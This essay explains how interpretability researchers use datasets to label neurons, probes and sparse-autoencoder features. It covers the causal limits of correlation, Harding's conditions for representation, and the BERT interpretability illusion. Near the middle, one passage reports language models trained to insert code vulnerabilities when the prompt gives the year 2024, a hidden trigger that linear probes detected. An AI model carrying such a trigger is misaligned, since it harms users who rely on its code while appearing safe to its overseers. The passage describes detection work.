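# Can correlations in datasets explain what a neural network represents?

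## How researchers use data to say what a network represents

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a stack of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the numbers before it. Training sets the weights in this computation, but nobody decides what the intermediate numbers should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. They often run many inputs through the trained network, record the numbers inside it, and look for what the inputs have in common when a particular number is high. Claims such as "this neuron detects table lamps" or "this layer encodes parts of speech" usually come from this kind of work.

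One such case comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 164,246 sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora through BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They sorted the sentences by how strongly each one activated neuron 221 in layer 12, the last layer. Three of the sentences near the top are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears.

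At a minimum, the list shows that questions about song meanings score very high on neuron 221 within this collection of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention two bolder readings, that the neuron encodes a concept related to song titles or that it encodes the particular syntax of those questions. Either reading is a claim about what the number represents inside BERT for any sentence, but the list only covers sentences from Quora.

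### Activations, neurons and directions

An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that part of a network produces for a given input. The version of BERT in this study produces 768 numbers per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by the last layer's vector for a special marker that opens every input.

Suppose a much smaller network has three numbers per layer, and a sentence produces the activation h = (2, −1, 0.5). Each position in the vector is a neuron, so the first neuron's activation is 2. A direction is any fixed vector in this space of activations, and an input's score on a direction is the dot product of that direction with the input's activation. For the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. For the direction (1, 0, 0), the score is 2, which is the first neuron's activation.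 A neuron is therefore a direction along one axis, and most methods for interpreting neurons work on other directions without change.

In a transformer, the design behind BERT and today's chat assistants, each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the updated vector, leaving out a rescaling step, as the previous vector plus the output of an attention module, which moves information between token positions, plus the output of a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. A claim about what layer 12 represents is therefore a claim about a vector that holds the sum of the outputs of all the layers up to that point.

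Researchers became interested in directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate strongly on several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions nearly at right angles. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Whether individual axes are meaningful also depends on the part of the network. As Barez and colleagues explain, the inner layer of a multi-layer perceptron applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which singles out the axes there. No operation does this in the residual stream.

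### From the highest-scoring inputs to labelled concepts

The procedure behind the song questions is called top-activating examples. It scores every input in a dataset by how strongly it activates a chosen neuron or direction, then returns the handful with the highest scores. A person reads the list and names a pattern. In the BERT study, the annotators read ten sentences at a time, and the pattern could be a shared topic, phrase or even length. The dataset needs no labels, since the person supplies the concept after reading the list.

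Reading lists is slow, and two readers may see different things. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the reader with a set of labels. They assembled Broden, an image dataset in which people or automatic rules had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects and 11 colours, along with scenes, materials and textures. Network dissection then treats each unit of an image network as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

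1. Run every image through the network. The unit produces a coarse map of activations across each picture.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and keep the regions at or above the threshold. These regions form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that lie in both the mask and the labelled region by the number that lie in either, summed over the images that carry labels of that category. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
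5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided the IoU exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels across the dataset, lamps cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 400 / 3,600, or about 0.11, which is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector if no other concept has a higher IoU. The cut-off is low, though Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs left the ranking of networks the same. They also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. Among the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of labels that people had written.

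Dissection also gave researchers a way to test whether neurons should be labeled individually. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a layer of 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. This need not change how well the network classifies images, because the network can undo the rotation exactly. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. In that layer, at least, the original axes matched nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary directions did.

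Dissection can only output a concept on its list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the list by allowing combinations with AND, OR and NOT. Ordinary dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula that includes tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds but excludes football fields fits the same unit better, with an IoU of 0.17. Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their concepts there included whether a given word occurs in the first or the second sentence, and one neuron's best formula depended largely on "man" appearing in the first sentence but not the second.

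### Probes and concept vectors

Researchers use dissection to test whether a single unit matches a concept, and probes to test whether some combination of a layer's activations predicts it. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations while the network stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes the original model and its training dataset from the probe and its own dataset. The probe dataset consists of the inputs and labels used to train a probe or label a neuron, and it is usually not the network's training data. For example, a researcher might take a model trained to judge whether a review is positive and probe it with sentences in which every word is tagged with its part of speech.

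For a property that is either present or absent, the usual linear probe is logistic regression. It estimates the probability that the property is present as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the activation, w a vector of weights with one entry per neuron, and b a single number. If w is the direction v from the three-number example and b is −1, then w·h + b = 0.6 and p is about 0.65. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and adjusts them to make the cross-entropy as small as possible, that is, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). The weights w form a vector in activation space, so a trained linear probe supplies a direction as well as a set of predictions.

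Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the version for many classes and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a separate probe after each block of layers in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, to predict those same classes. The probes' error on validation images fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block.

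A probe can memorise the examples it trained on, so researchers score it on held-out examples. Accuracy is the share of these that it classifies correctly, usually with a threshold of 0.5. The other common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three held-out positives receive probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negatives receive 0.6 and 0.2. Accuracy is 3 out of 5, because the positive at 0.4 and the negative at 0.6 are misclassified. Of the six pairs of one positive and one negative, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which helps when the probe ranks examples well but its probabilities are all too high or too low.

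If a probe scores well, researchers commonly say that the layer contains information about the property. A layer can contain this information without the network using it. Belinkov found that researchers were imprecise about this distinction and often used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find concept activation vectors by nearly the same procedure, but let the user define the concept by collecting examples of it. For "striped", the user gathers photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.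 Some of their experiments used as few as 30 images from a search engine.

Kim and colleagues then used the vector to calculate, for each photograph of a zebra, how fast the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activation moved a tiny distance along the striped direction. This is a directional derivative, the dot product of the concept vector with the gradient of the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. Random photographs also yield a vector, so the researchers repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. The derivative concerns the network's output, so the score measures more than agreement with labels, but the name "striped" still comes entirely from the photographs someone chose.

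### Labels written by a language model

With the methods so far, someone has to choose the neuron or the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its own directions. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations out of a few items from a long list. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes an activation x and computes

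c = ReLU(Mx + b), then x̂ = Mᵀc,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix M is a direction, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its coefficient in c. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term is the error of the reconstruction, and the second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. An SAE feature is one of the resulting directions, and its coefficient is its activation on that input.

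These features have no labels, and there may be millions of them, so researchers usually have a language model describe them, following a procedure that Bills and colleagues published in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. They give a language model passages on which a feature is active, and it writes a short description. A model then uses only that description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Cunningham and colleagues list the results for the first five features of one layer of a small model. Among them, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a description about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the true activations.

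Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper pipeline. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and had it write a description. They put the cost at $200 per million features. To score a description, they tested whether a model given the description could distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

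A feature's label depends on which passages researchers use to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that the highest-activating passages often gave concise, specific descriptions that fitted those passages but missed the rest of the feature's range. Sampling evenly from weak to strong activations could give descriptions too broad to be informative. The choice of corpus also affects which features can be described at all. In one large SAE, 15% of the features never became active in the 10 million tokens. On another corpus, closer to the SAE's training text, that share was 1%.

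A low score can mean that the feature is hard to describe or that the description is poor. To avoid this ambiguity, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes skipping the written description and judging directly whether the passages that activate the feature belong together.

### What the methods share

Mu and Andreas state dissection in a general form that also loosely fits the other methods. Given a neuron n, a set of candidate concepts, and a measure δ of how similar the neuron's activations are to each concept over some inputs, the explanation of n is the concept with the highest δ. Every method here needs a part of the network, a dataset, a concept and a measure of agreement, though sometimes the measure is only a reader's impression.

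| Method | Part of the network | Dataset | Where the concept comes from | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | A neuron or direction | Inputs without labels | A person who reads the list | A pattern the reader sees |
| Network dissection | One unit | Images with labelled regions | The label set | IoU |
| Linear probe | A layer, through one direction | Inputs with labels | The labels | Held-out accuracy or AUROC |
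| Concept activation vector | A layer, through one direction | Concept examples and random examples | The choice of examples | How well a linear boundary separates them |
| SAE feature with a written label | A learned direction | A large text corpus | A language model | How well the label predicts activations |

A dataset-based explanation is a claim about what a part of a network represents, based on how that part's activations vary with the inputs or labels of a dataset. The phrase adapts a heading in *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works. They used "dataset-based" for methods that interpret single neurons and covered probes in a separate chapter, but the definition here includes both. They warned that dataset-based methods are all limited by how diverse the dataset's examples are and how good its labels are, which is also true of probes.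 Bau and colleagues had already noted a similar limitation in their own work, since a unit that matches a concept missing from the Broden dataset will look uninterpretable.

Räuker and colleagues contrast these methods with interventions, in which a researcher changes activations during a run and observes how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher removes the contribution of a neuron or direction, for example by setting it to zero, to see how this affects the output. In activation patching, they copy activations saved from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the output shifts towards the first run's output. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations to push the output towards or away from a concept.

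Cunningham and colleagues used both a dataset and an intervention to study a single SAE feature. In the dataset, the feature was active almost only on apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the next-token prediction that fell most was "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's".

Researchers still use dataset-based methods routinely in 2026. In their survey, Barez and colleagues count probes among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. Researchers use probes to find which layer holds a piece of information and to detect behaviour that the output doesn't reveal. In one example from the survey, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes predicted whether this hidden trigger was active with an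 AUROC above 0.99. Labelling SAE features has also become more automated. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that runs its own code to generate, refine and rank hypotheses about the features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

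## What "represents" claims, and what correlation can support

Suppose a researcher wants to know why BERT fills the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" and not "wave". The sentence comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosopher's account of what it takes for part of a language model to represent something. The researcher labels a few thousand sentences by whether the subject is singular or plural and trains a linear probe on one layer. The probe does well on held-out sentences. She concludes that BERT represents the number of the subject, and that this is why it prefers the singular verb. If z is the property and D the probe dataset, her reasoning runs:

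1. A probe predicts z from the network's activations on D.
2. So the activations carry information about z.
3. So the network represents z.
4. So z helps explain what the network does.

The probe's score shows only that the activations correlate with the labels in D. If singular subjects in D mostly occur in short sentences, the probe could be tracking sentence length, a confound, instead of number. The score supports step 2 if "carry information about z" means "predict these labels on data like D", but it may not if the phrase means that the activations would still track number in sentences of any length.

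Step 3 moves from what an outsider can read in the activations to what the network does with them. This is easy to miss because machine learning researchers often call any vector inside a network "a representation". Harding points out that explaining behaviour requires the stronger sense used in the philosophy of cognitive science. In that sense, the claim that a network represents number supports statements such as "if the network hadn't represented number, it would have failed at this task".

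Step 4 can be false even if step 3 is true. BERT could represent the subject's number and use it to predict a later pronoun, but predict the verb from the number of the first noun. In this sentence the first noun is "man", so BERT would predict "waves" either way.

### A network that carries a number it never uses

Step 3 can fail even when the first two steps hold perfectly, as in this very small network. The input is two independent numbers, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The hidden layer copies them, so h = (x1, x2). The output is x1.

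A linear probe for x2 with weights w = (0, 20) and b = −10 gives a probability of about 0.99995 when x2 is 1 and 0.00005 when x2 is 0, so its accuracy is 100% and its AUROC is 1. For the input (1, 0), the hidden layer is (1, 0) and the output is 1. If we overwrite the second hidden number with 1, the output is still 1. Overwriting the second number doesn't change the output for the other three inputs either, because the output does not depend on it. If we instead overwrite the first number with 0, the output drops to 0.

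The probe's result is correct here, because the hidden layer does contain x2. More data or a stricter held-out test would only confirm this.

A sensible training process could still leave a useless number in the network, because whatever an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. BERT also learned to predict missing words of every kind, so a layer could easily carry something that matters for one prediction while the network is making another.

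### Information that was already in the input

A probe could also have read x2 directly from the toy network's input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this observation into a general doubt about probing. They took the goal of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between an activation h and a property z:

I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h).

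H(z) is the entropy of z, the uncertainty about it in bits before seeing h. H(z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing h. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than H(z | h), so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(z) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between z and h. For parts of speech in English, H(z) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore carried at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, up to estimation error.

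Since a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the most accurate probe available, against the common advice to keep probes simple. But this is only a lower bound, so a probe can fail either because the information is missing or because the probe is poor.

The network computes h from the input x and nothing else, and no computation on x can add information about z that x lacked. This is the data-processing inequality:

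I(h; z) ≤ I(x; z).

If x can be recovered exactly from h, then x is also the result of a computation on h. The same rule then gives I(x; z) ≤ I(h; z), so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to two different sentences or positions. They considered this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, though they set aside the limited precision of numbers in a computer. Under this assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the input sentence, and we can know this without training a probe.

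The equality depends on being able to recover the input from the hidden layer. If the toy network's hidden layer kept only x1, then I(h; x2) would be 0 while I(x; x2) would still be 1 bit. Mutual information can therefore be used to detect what a network has discarded. But if the network has discarded nothing, the raw text contains just as much information about z as the layer does, and it would be odd to say that a typed sentence represents its own parts of speech in the sense that step 3 needs.

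Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that probes don't quite measure mutual information in practice. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors should never contain less information than fastText's, because in theory BERT's vector for a word is enough to identify the word. Yet for parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these theoretically impossible results to the difficulty of learning the right decoding from a finite training set. So even large probes, chosen to approximate the true mutual information, partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

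### Does ease of extraction rescue the inference?

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may be interesting because it makes grammatical information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define this better. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. First choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(z | h) is then the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in V can achieve on z when it receives h, and H_V(z | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve when it receives nothing. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

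I_V(h → z) = H_V(z | ∅) − H_V(z | h).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader with realistic computing power can learn almost nothing about the plans from the encrypted version, and decryption makes the information usable.

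Even a small neural network can increase the information that a linear probe can use. Let the input be two random bits, a and b, and let z be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A logistic probe on (a, b) minimizes cross-entropy by predicting 50% for every input, so the usable information for linear probes is 0, even though the mutual information between (a, b) and z is 1 bit. A hidden layer can compute u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(a + b − 1). Since u − 2v equals z for all four inputs, a linear probe on this layer can read z perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

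This is a good answer to the argument from the data-processing inequality, since a linear probe can read z from the hidden layer but not from the input. Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error of estimating usable information from a sample, provided that V isn't too complex.

But it doesn't get us to step 3. In the first toy network, x2 is very easy to extract because it is one of the coordinates of h, and the network still doesn't use it. A defender could reply that x2 was equally easy to read in the input, so the hidden layer didn't make it any easier to read. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this kind of worry by using V-information to measure how much a layer adds to a chosen baseline. But suppose we combine the two toy networks, so that the hidden layer is (x1,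 u, v) and the output is still x1. The hidden layer now makes z far easier to read than the input did, and overwriting u and v still doesn't change the output.

If a property is easy to extract from a layer, that is evidence that the earlier layers have made it available, but the later layers may not use it. This is true beyond toy networks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Elazar and others on BERT in which a property's probing accuracy did not correlate with its importance to the model's task.

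The result also depends on V, which the researcher chooses. A linear probe may miss information that later layers can decode, and a large probe may extract information that those layers can't. Ideally, V would contain the kinds of decoding the rest of the network can carry out, but nobody knows in general what those are.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding sets out three conditions for saying that activations represent a property of the input. She takes them from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

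**Information.** The activations carry information about the property. Harding considers a probe that succeeds on held-out inputs enough to show this, so the subject-number probe and the probe for x2 in the toy network would both qualify.

**Use.** The network uses that information to perform the task. To test this, a researcher reduces the information in the activation, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing number information moves these to 50% each, the model was using it. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the intervention has probably disturbed something else, even if the model now does worse at its task. In the toy network, x2 fails this condition.

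Removing information about number is difficult because the researcher's probe isn't part of the network. An intervention might change the probe's output without removing the information that the later layers use. It might also damage the network's information about sentence structure, in which case the change in the verb would be weak evidence about number. Harding therefore asks that the intervention make *every* plausible probe for number less certain, while barely changing the outputs of probes for other properties. She provisionally suggests that a probe is a plausible stand-in for the later layers only if it is linear and no smaller probe of the same kind does as well.

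No experiment can check every probe or every other property, but researchers can train several probes and control for the properties that seem most likely to matter. On Harding's account, a claim about representation can therefore have more or less support. She also allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties the network represents when the two are closely correlated in the training data and no intervention can separate them.

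**Misrepresentation.** The activation should be able to represent the property incorrectly. In Harding's invented example, a version of BERT trained to judge grammaticality wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", possibly because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would shift the activation until the probes read "noun", again leaving other properties unchanged. If the explanation is right, BERT should then give a higher probability to "grammatical". A layer with no information about parts of speech would have no such error to correct.

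The third condition goes back to a problem in older theories of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that starts from the idea of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, nothing could represent falsely.

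Probes measure a looser, statistical kind of information that allows exceptions, but an exception alone isn't a misrepresentation. Smoke usually indicates fire, yet smoke from a smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything. On Harding's account, an activation misrepresents an input only when later layers use it and so process the input as though it had a label it doesn't have, which usually makes the output worse.

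Other philosophers doubt that the third condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which may suit particular experiments but not a general theory. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has counterparts to Harding's first two conditions and calls the third redundant for its purposes. Dropping the third condition wouldn't rescue the toy probe, since x2 already fails the condition on use. The third condition seems most valuable for explaining a model's mistakes, which a successful probe can't do on its own.

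### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The tests for Harding's conditions require different kinds of evidence. A probe needs only recorded activations, the test for use changes them, and the "waltzes" test concerns one particular sentence. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort claims about the inside of a network in a similar way. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests and complies with others.

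| Level | Question about refusal | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals) |
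| Counterfactual | For this jailbreak, which worked, what change in the activations would have led to a refusal? | In this run, that change would have caused a refusal | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Probes, top-activating examples and written labels for SAE features provide only first-level evidence, however accurate they are.

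The second and third levels are harder to tell apart. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". Joshi and colleagues follow Pearl in answering this kind of third-level question in three steps: inferring from the actual run everything else that determined the output, changing the activation, and recomputing the output with those other factors held fixed. They say that activation patching performs only the middle step, so they place it on the second level.

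This distinction disappears in the toy network. The input determines everything, so we can rerun the same input with one number changed and see what would have happened. It isn't obvious why a transformer with fixed weights and no randomness should be very different, and Joshi and colleagues leave the question of when patching gives the counterfactual answer to future research. The gap between the first level and the second exists either way.

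An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer a question if we could compute it exactly. For a refusal probe, the estimand is how well the activations predict refusal. For the question "does this layer influence refusal?", it is how the refusal rate would change if someone set the layer's activations to a different value. A larger dataset improves the estimate of the first quantity but does not make it an estimate of the second.

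An estimand is *identifiable* if the available evidence rules out all but one value. Suppose a probe predicts refusal very accurately from a layer's activations. The layer may influence refusal, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both this layer and refusal. Both explanations fit the probe's score, so the layer's effect isn't identifiable from that score. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well an *equivalence class*.

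Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every input of the toy network's probe dataset. A probe for x2 then scores the same whether it puts its weight on the first hidden number, the second or both. Either number also predicts the output perfectly, so these data alone can't show which one the network uses. Overwriting just one of them would show which, and so would running inputs in which x1 and x2 differ.

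Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read 50 papers and assigned a level to the method and to the wording of 186 claims. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the claims that received a valid score, and two levels higher in 12.4%, as when a paper uses "encodes" to report a probing result.

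These figures depend heavily on how one reads a few verbs. Joshi and colleagues coded "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, though many researchers use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". With a more lenient coding of conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. When seven language models repeated the classification, agreement about the wording was only moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the underlying findings are wrong. But it does suggest that a reader can't tell from the word "encodes" alone if anyone has tested whether the network uses the information.

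### Probes as a source of hypotheses

In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept, and then test those hypotheses with interventions or other probing methods. One option is to change the concept in the input, for example by turning the dog in a picture into a cat, and observe how the output changes.

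Their main reason is that a probe can succeed on activations that don't affect the output, as the toy probe does. They add that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily find a spurious correlation.

Probes can miss things even when researchers use them only to suggest hypotheses. Like network dissection, a probe can only find concepts that someone has already labelled. A probe that is too simple can also fail to find information that the rest of the network decodes easily, which may lead a researcher to skip a layer that matters. Still, probes are easy to run and usually need less specialised data than interventions, so they are useful for choosing which layers to try first in a model with dozens of them.

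"Only" may be too strict for claims that stop at step 2. A researcher who says that refusal is decodable from a layer, on prompts like the ones she tested, makes no causal claim and doesn't need an intervention to support it. Sharkey and colleagues allow that a mere correlation is sometimes acceptable, if it also holds on the data where the probe will be used. The researcher with the subject-number probe wants to go further and explain why BERT chose "waves". Her probe gives her a layer to intervene on and a prediction to check. If she removes the information about number, BERT should become less sure whether to write "waves" or "wave".

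## Labels for neurons and features that change with the dataset

A label such as "questions about song meanings" is a claim about which inputs activate a neuron. It is a claim only about association, the first level of Pearl's ladder of causation, and anyone can check it by running more inputs through the network. Many labels stop fitting when the inputs come from a different dataset, even though labels should be the easiest part of interpretability to get right.

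### Neuron 221 on other text

Bolukbasi and colleagues began with only Quora sentences, on which many neurons in BERT's last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. They then tried to confirm these meanings on 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia. On Quora, neuron 221 was most active on questions about songs. On the Wikipedia sentences, it was most active on sentences that open with a date, such as one about an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940 and another about Queen's manager announcing a new recording contract on 20 August 2010. Someone who saw only these sentences might conclude that the neuron encodes historical events. On 198,085 sentences from online novels, it was most active on sentences about characters taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

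To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus of 203,736 sentences from across Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences. They picked neurons at random and collected the ten sentences from a corpus that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions, and as a control they drew ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked at each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether it belonged to a neuron, a random direction or the control. A property counted as a pattern if at least three of the ten sentences shared it.

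| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

These are small samples, and only five of the neuron sets came from Quora. Still, the gap between 80% and 14% is far too wide to be luck, so the top sentences did share patterns, but which patterns they shared depended on the corpus. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

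The strangest result in the table is that a random direction in BERT's last layer looked just as meaningful as a neuron. By contrast, when Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of an image network, most of the matches with nameable concepts disappeared. Either BERT encodes a meaning in nearly every direction, or the ten sentences that score highest along nearly any direction have something in common. The second explanation seems more likely, since the patterns changed with the corpus.

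### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. One is that the corpora lie in different parts of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from based on its activation, so the Quora questions furthest along a direction are in a different region from the novel sentences furthest along it. The researchers also compared the ranges of the top ten activations for every neuron and every pair of corpora. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other.

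This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why there is a pattern at all. The researchers attribute the existence of patterns to BERT placing similar sentences close together. Similarly, the ten northernmost villages in Norway probably share a dialect, because neighbouring villages usually do, and the ten northernmost villages in Italy share a different one. Neither list shows that latitude encodes dialect.

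To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a neuron's top sentences were about as close to one another as each was to its nearest neighbours in the full activation space. They scored the overlap between the two sets of closeness values, where 1 would mean identical distributions. The average score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). Because both scores are very low, I think the result supports the idea that closeness contributes to the patterns more strongly than it supports the researchers' conclusion that closeness is their primary source.

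A few odd sentences also recur across the neurons' top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences that lie furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in these lists. Many of these outliers contain nested quotation marks, as do the song questions that seemed to activate neuron 221 strongly. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted without the most distant 1% of sentences, and even without the most distant 10%.

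The remaining source is the annotators. The six annotators' average number of reported patterns per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6. In 38% of the random sets, one annotator saw a pattern where the other saw none.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could arrange a concept in its activation space:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along the direction leads to sentences that are more and more likely to contain the concept.
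- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A **local concept** is a cluster of similar sentences. No direction exists along which the concept becomes steadily more common.

On the map, cold is close to a global concept, because it generally gets colder towards the north anywhere in Europe. Speaking Dutch is more like a dataset-level concept, because it becomes more common towards the north of Belgium but not towards the north of Spain, and a village dialect is a local concept.

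A list of the top ten sentences is a poor way to tell local concepts from global ones. It can show a pattern when the concept is only local, as with the villages, and it can hide a global concept. For example, if a direction mixes ten global concepts and each sentence expresses just one of them, the top ten sentences might include one example of each, and a reader would see no pattern.

The researchers therefore also ran a test that used every sentence. They took the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in each corpus and treated the presence of a token as a rough stand-in for a concept. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences in a corpus by activation, split them into five equal groups and counted each token in each group. They called a neuron-token pair monotonic if the count rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. Five different counts can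 come in 120 orders, two of which are monotonic, so chance would make 1.7% of pairs monotonic in a given corpus.

| Corpora in which the pair is monotonic | Share of neuron/token pairs |
|---|---|
| One given corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
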